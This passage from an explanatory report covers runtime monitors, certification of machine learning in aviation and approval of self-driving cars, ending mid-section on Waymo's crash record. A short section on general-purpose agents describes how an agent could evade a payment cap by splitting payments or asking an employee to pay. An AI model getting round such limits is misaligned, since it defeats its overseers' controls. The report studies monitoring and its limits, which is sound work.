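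Engineers must choose *h* so that the command appears in the inequality and some available command satisfies it in every safe state. If *h* were the gap alone, the command would not appear in the inequality, because braking affects the gap only by changing the speed. In the example, full braking satisfies the inequality in every safe state.

Hobbs and colleagues write that such filters avoid chattering because their output varies smoothly. However, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chattering as a weakness of safety filters. It also says designs that blend two controllers are hard to certify, and recommends Simplex for systems with limited computing power.

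### A safe distance between two cars

A stationary obstacle is a simple case, because only one vehicle moves. Engineers at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, proposed rules for traffic in 2017 under the name *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*. One of them gives the minimum distance between a car and the one ahead of it:

*d* = *v*₁*t* + *at*²/2 + (*v*₁ + *at*)²/2*b* − *v*₂²/2*c*.

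Here *v*₁ is the speed of the car behind and *v*₂ that of the car ahead. The rule assumes that the car ahead brakes at up to *c*. The car behind takes time *t* to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to *a*. It then brakes at *b* or harder.

Let both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with *t* = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *c* = 8 metres per second squared. During the response time, the car behind may speed up to 21 metres per second and cover 10.25 metres. It then needs 55.1 metres to stop, while the car ahead needs only 25. The minimum distance is therefore

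*d* = 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40 metres,

or a gap of about two seconds. A monitor can use this distance as its outer limit and start braking slightly before the car reaches it.

The guarantee depends on the assumed accelerations. If a wet road reduces the car's own braking to 3 metres per second squared while the car ahead, with better tyres, can still brake at 8, the required distance rises to about 59 metres. If the car ahead hits a stationary lorry and stops almost instantly, the car behind needs about 65 metres. Engineers could always assume such cases, but other drivers would keep moving into the larger gap, and the car would have to slow down each time to restore it. If they assume that nobody brakes harder than 6 metres per second squared, the distance falls to 32 metres, but the car may hit one that brakes harder.

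### Flight experience with Auto GCAS

In one of the clearest successes of runtime assurance in flight, the untrusted controller was a human pilot. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from more than 17,000 to less than 8,000 feet (about 5,200 to 2,400 metres) in under ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the US Air Force had introduced the system less than two years earlier.

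Auto GCAS is a form of Simplex. It predicts the path of a single escape manoeuvre and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path comes within a safety margin of the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

Fenn and colleagues find the evidence that runtime assurance works in aviation compelling. But Auto GCAS, the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, has an unusually easy task, because mountains do not move and its designers could store their positions in advance. A car's emergency braking is as simple as the F-16's escape manoeuvre, but its designers cannot store in advance where pedestrians will be.

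### Monitors that share the network's sensors

The car's monitor therefore has to measure the gap with sensors. If it uses the same camera software as the network, it may miss a pedestrian the network misses, and the proof about stopping distances will not help.

Suppose the camera software misses one obstacle in 10,000. A monitor that relies on that software misses the same obstacles. Suppose the monitor instead has its own radar, which misses one in 1,000. If the camera software and radar failed independently, both would miss only one obstacle in 10 million. But if heavy spray hides one obstacle in 100,000 from both, they will both miss about one in 100,000, which is a hundred times as many.

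F3269 requires a component that checks whether sensor readings are plausible and consistent with one another. It can catch a speed reading that jumps from 20 to 200 metres per second in an instant, but it is much less likely to catch a camera that misses a child and reports an empty road, because empty roads are common and the reading looks plausible.

Fenn and colleagues discuss giving the monitor separate sensors to detect conditions in which the network is known to perform worse, such as poor light. They also report the objection that the main system will usually have better sensors and software than any monitor. A simple monitor may therefore detect less than the network it is meant to overrule. Engineers can add a program that detects unfamiliar images, but many such programs are learned, so they raise the same certification problem as the network.

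### Systems that cannot simply stop

A car can usually stop, though stopping in a tunnel or on a level crossing is dangerous. A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving. Its backup controller can keep it circling at a safe height only until the fuel runs out, so the controller also needs a plan for landing. A surgical robot that freezes halfway through a stitch may leave the patient bleeding. Even where a fallback exists, such as returning an insulin pump to a preset dose or halting trading on an exchange, using it may do harm.

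Designers often make a person the backup, so the monitor has to allow for that person's reaction time. If an inattentive driver needs five seconds to take over, a car at 20 metres per second covers 100 metres before it begins to brake. With the same brakes, it needs about 133 metres to stop instead of 43. The monitor would have to alert the driver at a distance where most obstacles are still harmless.

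A limited backup also restricts the learned controller. A neural network flying an aircraft may handle a steep turn safely, but if the backup cannot recover from that turn, the monitor has to block it. The system may then lose the performance gain that led its maker to use a network.

### False alarms

Real emergencies are rare, so even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a car's monitor makes ten checks a second and raises a false alarm on one check in a million. The car will brake needlessly about once every 28 hours. If a real emergency occurs once every 10,000 hours, there will be about 360 false alarms for each real emergency.

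Drivers or pilots may switch off a system that intervenes unnecessarily. During a study of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch it off. Its designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. In a 1995 study, the designers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. They concluded from the results that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

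That solution leaves little room for error in the prediction. Moving the trigger earlier gives more protection but causes more false alarms, and only a better prediction can increase protection while reducing false alarms. The acceptable balance depends on the system. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a lift door can often reopen needlessly, because people can take the stairs, but it must almost never miss someone standing in the way.

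### Backups that conflict

A backup that works on its own may fail when another acts at the same time. Suppose one backup brakes for obstacles and another steers around vehicles that cut in. On a dry road, the tyres might provide at most 8 metres per second squared of acceleration in any direction. Braking at 6 and turning at 6 are each within that limit, but doing both at once requires about 8.5, so the car slides. If the proof for each backup assumed that all the grip was available, both proofs would be valid, but neither would cover this case.

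F3269 applies to several runtime assurance systems in one aircraft only if they do not compete to control the same output. If they do compete, designers can combine them into a single system that looks for a manoeuvre satisfying every limit. Hobbs and colleagues say this gives better results but costs much more and takes longer to develop. Designers can instead have the aircraft deal with the most urgent danger first. It might then avoid the ground by flying into forbidden airspace, which may or may not be acceptable.

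*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) proposes stating what each component assumes about the others and deriving the switching rules from those assumptions. For the car, the designers would have to state how much grip the braking proof assumes, and an assessor could then see that the steering backup does not leave enough grip for braking.

### General-purpose agents

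All these designs need a definition of an unsafe state or action. Engineers can define one for a car in terms of distances and speeds, but nobody has a complete list of unsafe actions for a general-purpose agent that reads email, writes programs and makes purchases. Deleting a file may be harmless if a copy exists but disastrous otherwise. If developers forbid any payment above $1,000, the agent could make several smaller payments or ask an employee to pay.

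Finding the recoverable states is also much harder. The monitor in the car can calculate whether braking will still stop it in time, but no equation predicts how people will react to a message. Stopping the agent is easy, but doing so does not undo the effects of an email that someone has already read. A monitor that judged the meaning of each action would probably have to be another language model, which engineers could not prove reliable either.

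Developers can still enforce narrow limits from outside the agent. For example, a small program that controls the agent's access to a bank account can cap the agent's spending at $1,000 a day. Engineers can prove that the cap holds, but it doesn't limit the harm the agent could do by sending an email.

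## Certifying machine learning in aviation

In aviation, engineers work out what would happen if a software function failed. The worse the result, the higher the software level and the more evidence the authority demands. An authority may accept a lower level, for example C instead of A, for a learned component paired with a verified monitor.

### Severity classes and DO-178C

Regulators sort failures into five classes. The probabilities below apply to large airliners, and small aircraft have less demanding ones.

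| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or an overwhelmed crew | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 |
| Major | Much higher crew workload, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 |
| Minor | Slightly higher workload | 10⁻³ | D | 26 |
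| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No limit | E | 0 |

The figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from old accident records. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these accidents. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed all system failures together to cause at most one such accident per ten million flight hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share, which is 10⁻⁷/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

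Engineers can calculate such probabilities for hardware. If two independent pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10¹⁰ hours. Software failures come from design mistakes rather than wear, and nobody has a comparable way to calculate their probability. The industry's software standard, DO-178C, therefore sets objectives for the development process. Developers must plan the work, write and review requirements, trace them to code and test against them. Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but someone independent of the developer must check 30 of the objectives at level A, compared with 18 at level B.

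None of these objectives measures a failure rate. When an authority accepts a level A program, it has found that the developers followed a process it considers strict enough for a function whose failure could be catastrophic. It has not established that the program fails less than once in 10⁹ hours, which no feasible amount of testing could show. The best argument for this convention is that airliners have flown with such software for decades and very few accidents have resulted from code that departed from its requirements.

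### Objectives that a trained network cannot meet

DO-178C requires developers to refine their requirements until a programmer could write the code without further information. Nobody can do this for "detect a glider in a camera image". Reviewers must also confirm that the detailed requirements comply with the higher-level ones, so developers cannot solve the problem by calling the network's weights the detailed requirements. The code would trace to the weights, because it performs exactly the multiplications they specify, but reviewers cannot tell from a million numbers whether a network will detect gliders.

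As with the braking network, an assessor learns little from test coverage. This is true even at level A, where tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The only decision in a ReLU network may be whether a number is above zero, in which case a single image that makes some neurons positive and others negative meets this requirement.

Engineers also have to test abnormal conditions. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* gives equipment failures, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data as examples. Ordinary software has a specified range for each input, so testers know which values are abnormal. Abnormal camera images are harder to identify, because every pixel can have a valid value even when the scene is unlike anything in the training data.

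Other objectives are fairly easy to meet. The program that runs a trained network is short and conventional. It usually performs the same number of operations for every image, so engineers can bound its running time more easily than that of much hand-written software.

### How much authority the AI has

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft designs in the EU, adds a second scale for AI. This scale describes how decisions are divided between the system and its user. EASA (2026) summarised the scale's four levels for regulators from Asia and the Pacific, and mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of the agency's latest guidance, describes the sub-levels.

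| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Analyses information in the background, with no link to a decision | Sorting stored sensor data |
| 1 | Sharpens what a person perceives (1A) or helps the person choose (1B) | Highlighting nearby aircraft |
| 2 | Acts automatically under a person's oversight, towards the person's goal (2A) or a shared one (2B) | Steering along a runway while the pilot can override it |
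| 3 | Has full authority, with a remote person whom it can alert (3A) or nobody (3B) | Landing without a pilot |

An applicant needs both scales because they measure different things. A Level 1 display that shows a false altitude could contribute to a crash, while a Level 3 drone over an empty field might harm nobody.

At Level 3, EASA still has to satisfy the AI Act's requirement for human oversight. According to mefby, one of its proposals is an independent system that emulates a watchful person. The system resembles the monitor in ASTM F3269, and its designers would likewise have to show that it can detect important failures.

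### Learning assurance

In 2021, EASA proposed a substitute for the missing objectives. The agency wrote, as quoted by Aviation Today (2021), that assurance should shift towards the data and the learning process, and that the main challenge is to guarantee adequate performance on "unseen operational data". It called this approach *learning assurance*, meaning planned evidence that the data, training and trained model are fit for the intended function. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. EASA's process joins two Vs into a W, with one V for the data and training and the other for the program that runs on the aircraft.

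PilotEye, a camera system that warns pilots about other aircraft, can illustrate the steps. The Swiss company Daedalean developed it with Avidyne, an American maker of aircraft electronics. It uses a neural network to find aircraft, including gliders and drones that do not broadcast their positions.

The applicant begins by describing the conditions in which the system should work. The *operational domain* covers the whole system and might include daylight flight, clear of cloud and below 10,000 feet. EASA's *operational design domain* describes the conditions for the learned part in more detail, such as the angle of the sun, the background and the number of pixels another aircraft covers. According to mefby, the agency treats these descriptions as a "proxy" for traceability. An assessor can check whether an input was inside the declared domain, but cannot trace a particular output to a requirement.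 This is weaker evidence than traceability, because a network can still be wrong inside its domain.

The domain then determines what data the applicant must collect. Suppose the applicant distinguishes 5 kinds of light, 6 backgrounds, 8 directions, 10 types of aircraft and 5 distances. That makes 12,000 combinations, so 100 images of each would total 1.2 million. A *complete* dataset covers every combination, while a *representative* one contains them in the proportions that occur in flight. It is hard to achieve both with the same images. If one encounter in 10,000 involves a glider against snow, a random sample of 10,000 encounters has a 37 per cent chance of containing none. The applicant can add such images deliberately, but must then correct for their overrepresentation when estimating the average error. Even a complete dataset covers only the features that the applicant listed, and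 the ten aircraft types may not include hot-air balloons.

The test images must also be independent of the training images. Suppose the applicant films 200 encounters and takes 5,000 frames from each. If consecutive frames end up in both sets, the network can score well in the test by memorising the encounter. The total of a million frames also overstates the amount of independent evidence. If all the frames were independent, Hoeffding's bound would put the true error rate at most 0.12 percentage points above the measured one, with 95 per cent confidence. But frames from the same encounter may be almost interchangeable, so the effective sample size could be close to 200, which gives a margin of about 8.7 points.

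During training, the applicant records the network's design, settings and software so that an assessor can follow the work. The applicant also has to balance two kinds of error, because a network that is too simple misses real patterns, while one that is too flexible may memorise incidental details of its training images, such as the weather on the day the gliders flew. The applicant then fixes the weights. According to the product description on SourceHere, Ailumina Vista, the helicopter version of Daedalean's system, always gives the same output for the same image and does not learn in flight.

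### Generalisation, robustness and implementation

The next step is to verify that the network *generalises*, meaning that it performs about as well on new images as on the ones it learned from. Classical learning theory provides a bound that needs no separate test images, but it has to allow for every network that training could have produced. With *W* weights of 32 bits each, there are at most 2^(32*W*) such networks. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate exceeds the error rate on *n* independent training images by at most

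√((32*W* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*).

For a million weights and a million images, the bound is about 3.3, which gives no information because an error rate can never exceed 1. The applicant would need about 110 billion images to bring it down to one percentage point. Theorists have found tighter bounds, but a separate test set is usually more informative, because the Hoeffding bound for a fixed network does not depend on the network's size.

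The EU funded a research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find practical ways to check whether models generalise and are robust, and whether data is complete and representative. EASA calls these topics "central to making AI assurance practicable". In its 2024 guidance, Issue 02 of its concept paper, EASA said it would use MLEAP's results, certification projects and industry standards to complete the methods applicants could use to show compliance. Applicants therefore had a list of objectives before they had settled methods for meeting all of them.

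A robust network still detects an aircraft when the image is slightly darker, blurred or noisy. Unlike the proofs for ACAS Xu, proofs about camera images usually cover only small changes to particular images, so the makers of a traffic detector have to rely mainly on tests.

The second V begins when engineers convert the trained network into a program for the aircraft's computer. They often store the weights less precisely to save memory and time. With 8 bits for values between −1 and 1, each weight can be off by about 0.004. In a neuron that adds up 1,000 inputs of size 1, these errors could shift the total by almost 4 if they all had the same sign. Most would cancel, but the applicant still has to test the converted network because the earlier results are for a slightly different one. DO-178C's ordinary objectives apply well to the code at this stage.

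After approval, the operator must watch for falling performance and changes in the system's input data. According to mefby, EASA accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learned system and aims to limit and manage the remaining uncertainty. That is a realistic aim, but learning assurance, like DO-178C, consists largely of rules for a development process, and it has almost no service experience compared with the decades for DO-178C.

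### PilotEye's progress towards approval

Daedalean was especially well placed to test the method because it had helped develop it. The company completed two joint projects with EASA. The first led to a March 2020 report on design assurance for neural networks, and the second ran from July 2020 to May 2021. In December 2021, according to Future Transport News' *Behind the Scenes*, Avidyne applied to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to an existing aircraft design. EASA is reviewing the same project in parallel.

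The developers want approval at level C, which in an airliner corresponds to failures with major effects. Ailumina Vista has had more than 1,200 hours of flight tests, according to SourceHere's description. Even if the system had never failed in that time, the 3/*n* bound would only show a failure rate below about one per 400 hours, whereas the table allows one major failure per 100,000 hours. The application therefore depends heavily on the development process.

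The safety of a system that warns of other aircraft also depends on the pilot. If the system misses a glider, a pilot who has kept looking out of the window is no worse off than without it. But EASA warns that people may trust AI systems too much, and a pilot who gets used to reliable warnings may look out less. The applicant therefore has to show how pilots behave with the system as well as how often it detects aircraft.

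The expected approval date has slipped several times. Warwick reported in *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* that Daedalean expected certification by early 2025 at the latest. AIN's *Situational Intelligence* (2025) reported that the regulators had completed two of four audits by June 2025 and that approval was expected at the end of that year. Such audits normally cover planning, development, verification and a final review, so the regulators had probably not yet checked the finished evidence.

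In October 2025, the pilots' association AOPA reported that no authority had yet certified safety-critical AI for civil aviation. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* attributes a later estimate to Guillaume Soudain, the head of EASA's AI programme, who said an AI-based traffic detection system might be approved early in 2026. He was probably referring to the same project. In January 2026, Destinus (2026) announced that it had bought Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs. Destinus said work on civil aviation would continue and the purchase would speed up the company's defence work. Neither the companies nor the regulators appear to have announced an approval since.

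These delays do not show that the system is unsafe. Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, told AOPA that nobody had begun a practical test of the new concepts before this project, so the regulators were trying out their method while applying it. But the process has already taken more than four years for a fairly easy first case, a level C system that assists a pilot who makes every decision.

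### The unfinished rules

The AI Act leaves its high-risk requirements for aircraft to aviation law, and EASA is now writing the aviation requirements. On 10 November 2025 it published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI at Levels 1 and 2. According to AVweb, comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will apply the general specifications to particular fields, such as aircraft design or aerodromes. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* said this proposal was planned for 2026.

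EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The new issue adds Level 3, reinforcement learning, and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from an explicit store of facts and rules (EASA, 2026). The concept paper is guidance and does not bind applicants.

The blogger mefby writes that Proposed Issue 03 covers only AI built for specific jobs, and quotes its statement that artificial general intelligence "falls outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified". The guidance still covers large language models and would let applicants build on existing ones, subject to strict limits on how serious a failure could be and a careful evaluation of performance. An applicant could therefore propose a language model for a narrow, low-risk task, but would have to justify it for that task alone.

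Mefby also describes a proposed credit for systems with a *net safety benefit*. If an applicant shows that a system makes flying safer overall, EASA could reduce its required assurance level by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures or below a set minimum. Conventional certification considers only the harm from failures, so a warning system gets no credit for the collisions it prevents. A one-step reduction could matter a great deal, since moving from level C to D in DO-178C removes 36 of 62 objectives. But the applicant would need to estimate the benefit well before the system had been used much in service. If the estimate depends on the same test images as the rest of the application, a gap in those images could hide a danger and also reduce the scrutiny that might have found it.

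Manufacturers are also waiting for an industry standard that could do for learned components what DO-178C does for ordinary software. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE (United States) and EUROCAE (Europe) is writing it under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. The committee published a statement of concerns in 2021. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), slides from a June workshop on open-source software in safety-critical systems, gave the end of 2026 as the planned publication date. An authority would still have to accept the published standard before applicants could rely on it.

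The FAA has so far moved more cautiously towards AI-specific rules. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, it favours gradual approval, starting with lower-risk uses, and distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in service. It also funds research into a different kind of evidence.

### Three properties instead of a list of objectives

The FAA and NASA are considering *overarching properties* as a basis for approving software that existing standards do not suit. An applicant would argue that its product has three properties. *Intent* means that the product's stated behaviour is what people need from it. *Correctness* means that the product behaves as stated in foreseeable conditions. *Innocuity* means that any part of the product that the stated behaviour does not require causes no unacceptable harm. Applicants could support these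 claims by meeting DO-178C's objectives or with other evidence.

Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, tried this on a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft towards the runway's centre line after touchdown. Their earlier example was at level D, and they assumed level A here to make the analysis harder. Neural networks use images from cameras on the nose and both wings to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line, and a conventional flight management system and autopilot steer. The study considers a Level 2 version, which a person can override, and a Level 3B version with no person involved.

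To establish intent, the applicant has to show that the requirements are right for the whole aircraft. A network could estimate the distance from the centre line accurately and still contribute to an accident if the autopilot steered back too sharply. Paul and colleagues therefore assess failures at several levels, from the network up to the complete system, and place a requirement on the flight management system as well as on the networks.

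To show correctness, the applicant returns to the evidence from learning assurance, including the data, the test results and the conditions in which the network is meant to work.

Innocuity is the hardest property to show for a network, because no one can identify the weights that might make it mistake a line of rubber marks for the centre line. The applicant can instead limit the effects of a wrong estimate. If the estimated distance from the centre line jumps from 1 to 8 metres in a tenth of a second, the aircraft would have to be moving sideways at 70 metres per second, so the flight management system can safely reject the reading. If the estimate drifted slowly towards the rubber marks, it would pass the same check. Comparing it with the estimates from the other two cameras might reveal the error, unless their networks had learned from similar pictures and made the same mistake.

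The study tests a form of argument and does not show that a real landing system is safe. To choose among four possible examples, Paul and colleagues gave "publishability" a weight of 9, safety criticality a weight of 1 and the maturity of existing verification evidence a weight of 0. They conclude that the approach is promising but needs further work before it is robust and practical across different levels of risk and autonomy. The report carries a notice that it "does not constitute FAA policy".

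Overarching properties give applicants more freedom than a fixed list, but applicants must state why each piece of evidence matters. The authority also has to exercise more judgement. An assessor can check with some confidence that a developer has met 71 objectives, but two competent assessors may disagree about whether an argument for innocuity is good enough. For the runway system, they would have to decide whether the applicant had considered every marking, reflection and patch of snow that could look like a centre line.

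## Approving self-driving vehicles on road and rail

Road regulators can draw on far more operating experience than the flight tests of Daedalean's traffic detector provided. According to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Waymo did not need a federal authority to approve the cars' driving first.

The engineering body SAE International grades driving automation by how much it leaves to a person. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research body, explains the grades. A Level 2 system needs a driver who stays alert throughout. A Level 3 system lets the driver look away in stated conditions but may prompt them to take over. A Level 4 system, such as Waymo's, needs no driver within its operational design domain,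 the conditions it is designed to drive in.

### Approval before sale, recall after it

Japan, like Europe, requires approval before sale. Its transport ministry approved the first Level 3 system, for slow motorway traffic, in November 2020, and Honda introduced it the following March. The EU has had a procedure for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022, under Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. The maker states the operational design domain and submits its safety evidence, and the authority audits the maker and runs its own tests. The procedure originally allowed at most 1,500 vehicles of each type a year.

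Britain adds a separate authorisation under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. To get it, a car must be able to drive itself safely and legally. Ministers must set safety principles at least as demanding as the standard of careful and competent human drivers. A company takes legal responsibility for how the car drives, and the person in the driving seat is not liable for most driving offences while the system is in control. In June 2025 the government said it would permit small taxi and bus pilots from spring 2026 and bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

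The federal standards behind American self-certification cover features such as brakes, lights and crash protection, but they do not test how well a car drives itself. A robotaxi with ordinary controls can therefore meet them all without any federal official examining its driving software. A maker that leaves out the steering wheel may need an exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads, and some, including California, require permits.

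The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) monitors self-driving vehicles once they are on the road. Since 2021 its Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, and the agency can order a recall if it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk. In September 2025 it announced three proposals to adapt equipment standards written for human drivers, such as those for wipers and gear selectors, but none of the proposals would test driving ability.

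American regulators learn of some dangerous behaviour only after it has occurred on a public road. European regulators can catch it earlier, but they may delay approving a car that would have prevented injuries.

### The UN regulation

In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted two texts on automated driving systems. One is a regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals, including Japan, Britain and the EU's members. It covers vehicles ranging from light four-wheelers to buses and heavy lorries (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The other is a global technical regulation with similar content for countries outside that system, such as the United States and China. A country that votes for a global technical regulation must start its own procedure for adopting it, but the procedure may end without a binding rule.

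The approval regulation is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that it was expected to take effect in about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, allows six months for objections. The regulation, provisionally number 185, will take effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of the participating countries and organisations object.

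A manufacturer will have to run an audited safety management system, show that its simulations and track tests are credible, and monitor its vehicles in use. It must also show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. Each vehicle must record safety-relevant data. UN News reports that it must also drive at least as well as a competent human driver.

The text sets no single number for that risk. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft relies on a safety case instead of one performance measure. Authorities can therefore consider dangers that a crash rate would miss, but two authorities may reach different verdicts on the same evidence. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules as a beginning but cautioned against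 treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

### Four standards for one car

Makers build these safety cases with the help of industry standards, which divide the work by the cause of harm.

| Standard | What it covers | Example for the braking network |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electronics and software | A memory error changes one of the weights |
| ISO 21448 | Harm when no part has failed | The network misses a pedestrian in heavy spray |
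| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of the AI component, including its data and training | The training images show too few wheelchairs |
| UL 4600 | The safety case for the whole autonomous vehicle | Nobody has planned what the car does after a collision |

ISO 26262 grades each possible malfunction by how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in situations where it could do so, and how easily the driver could prevent the harm. The grades run from A to D, the strictest, which allows about one dangerous random hardware failure per 10⁸ hours. With no driver aboard, a maker can hardly claim that anyone would prevent the harm, so many malfunctions move to a stricter grade.

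A network can fully satisfy ISO 26262 and still drive badly, because it may run exactly as trained on faultless hardware. ISO 21448 deals with this problem. It classifies driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the maker knows about them, and it calls for the maker to find unknown hazards as well as reduce known ones. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds requirements for data, training and monitoring that resemble EASA's learning assurance. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is quicker to produce and more provisional than a full standard.

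UL 4600 consists largely of topics that a safety case must address, including ones that a developer might overlook. A crash in 2023 shows the value of such a list. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) recounts how a vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, and the robotaxi then dragged the pedestrian. At that point, the car's ability to detect a person underneath it mattered more than the network's skill at avoiding collisions. The loss of public confidence ended Cruise's programme.

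### Waymo's crash record

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports the results of an early peer-reviewed comparison by Waymo researchers, which covered 7.1 million driverless miles. The rate of crashes with any reported injury was 80 per cent below the human benchmark, and the rate of police-reported crashes was 55 per cent below it. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), also peer-reviewed, extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions.

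Waymo now uses the same methods to update the comparison on its website. The table covers all 271.3 million miles, and its crash counts are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes.

| Crash outcome | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
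| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79 to 85% |

The intervals here come from the standard formula for counts of independent events and treat the human figures as exact. For example, an observed count of 3 is compatible with a long-run average between 0.6 and 8.8. Dividing these limits by 58 gives 1 and 15 per cent of the human rate, or reductions of 99 and 85 per cent. The intervals cover only chance variation, not errors from a badly chosen benchmark.

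The benchmark comes from police records and mileage estimates for the same counties. It excludes motorways and gives more weight to districts where Waymo drives more. Waymo also raises the injury crash figure for human drivers, because an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the expected number of injury crashes would be about 696 instead of 1,024, and the reduction would be 74 per cent. An error in the correction could change the reduction somewhat but could not account for all of it.

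Researchers at IIHS instead read the report of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it. This excluded incidents such as a light scrape to an expensive sensor. In about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, Waymo had 64 crashes that they judged reportable, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers. The same formula, which accounts only for chance, gives an interval of roughly 59 to 75 per cent for this reduction. They found an 81 per cent reduction in injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own figure.

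The two comparisons agree less well for San Francisco, where IIHS found 35 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes and Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes. They cover different outcomes and periods, and IIHS did not adjust the human rate for the districts where the robotaxis drive most. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues more generally that counting miles is not enough, because the result also depends on the benchmark, the place and the operating conditions.

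An authority applying the British or UN test would also want a stricter comparison, because Waymo's benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, while the legal standard is a competent driver. Nobody can directly calculate the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. If that rate were half the benchmark rate, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82 to about 64 per cent.

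Rear-end collisions may be the next problem to examine. Waymo lists 88 that caused injury, against 169 expected, compared with 15 injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, against 404 expected. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers, while other vehicles ran into the back of them only 40 per cent less often. Smoother braking by the robotaxis might prevent some of these collisions from behind, but better braking cannot prevent them all.

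Such evidence exists only for Waymo. Other companies must report crashes but not mileage, and they publish little or no mileage data. Teoh and colleagues judged that 35 per cent of Cruise's reported crashes may have been serious enough to report to the police, compared with 18 to 19 per cent for other companies. Without the mileage, they could not tell whether Cruise crashed more often per mile. Waymo's total also combines many software versions, so it is better evidence about the programme's history than about the version now on the road.

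### Deaths

Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant one. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 271.3 million miles of human driving would result in roughly three deaths. This is a rough guide, since the national rate includes motorways and country roads.

Even without a fatal crash, that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles in their calculation, and there has been one. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo car, and a person in another vehicle died. One fatal crash is compatible with a long-run average of between 0.03 and 5.6 fatal crashes over the same distance. The rough human figure is three, so the long-run rate could be close to zero or nearly twice the human rate. The interval also does not account for fault,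 which matters here because the Waymo car was standing still.

Indirect evidence is more encouraging. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced a human driver with the company's software. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the collision, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on how well the simulator reproduces people and sensors. Together with the fall in serious injuries, they make it likely that Waymo reduces deaths on the streets where it operates, but they don't give a reliable estimate of the reduction. They also don't cover motorways, where speeds are higher and Waymo has driven few miles.

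### From a passed school bus to a recall

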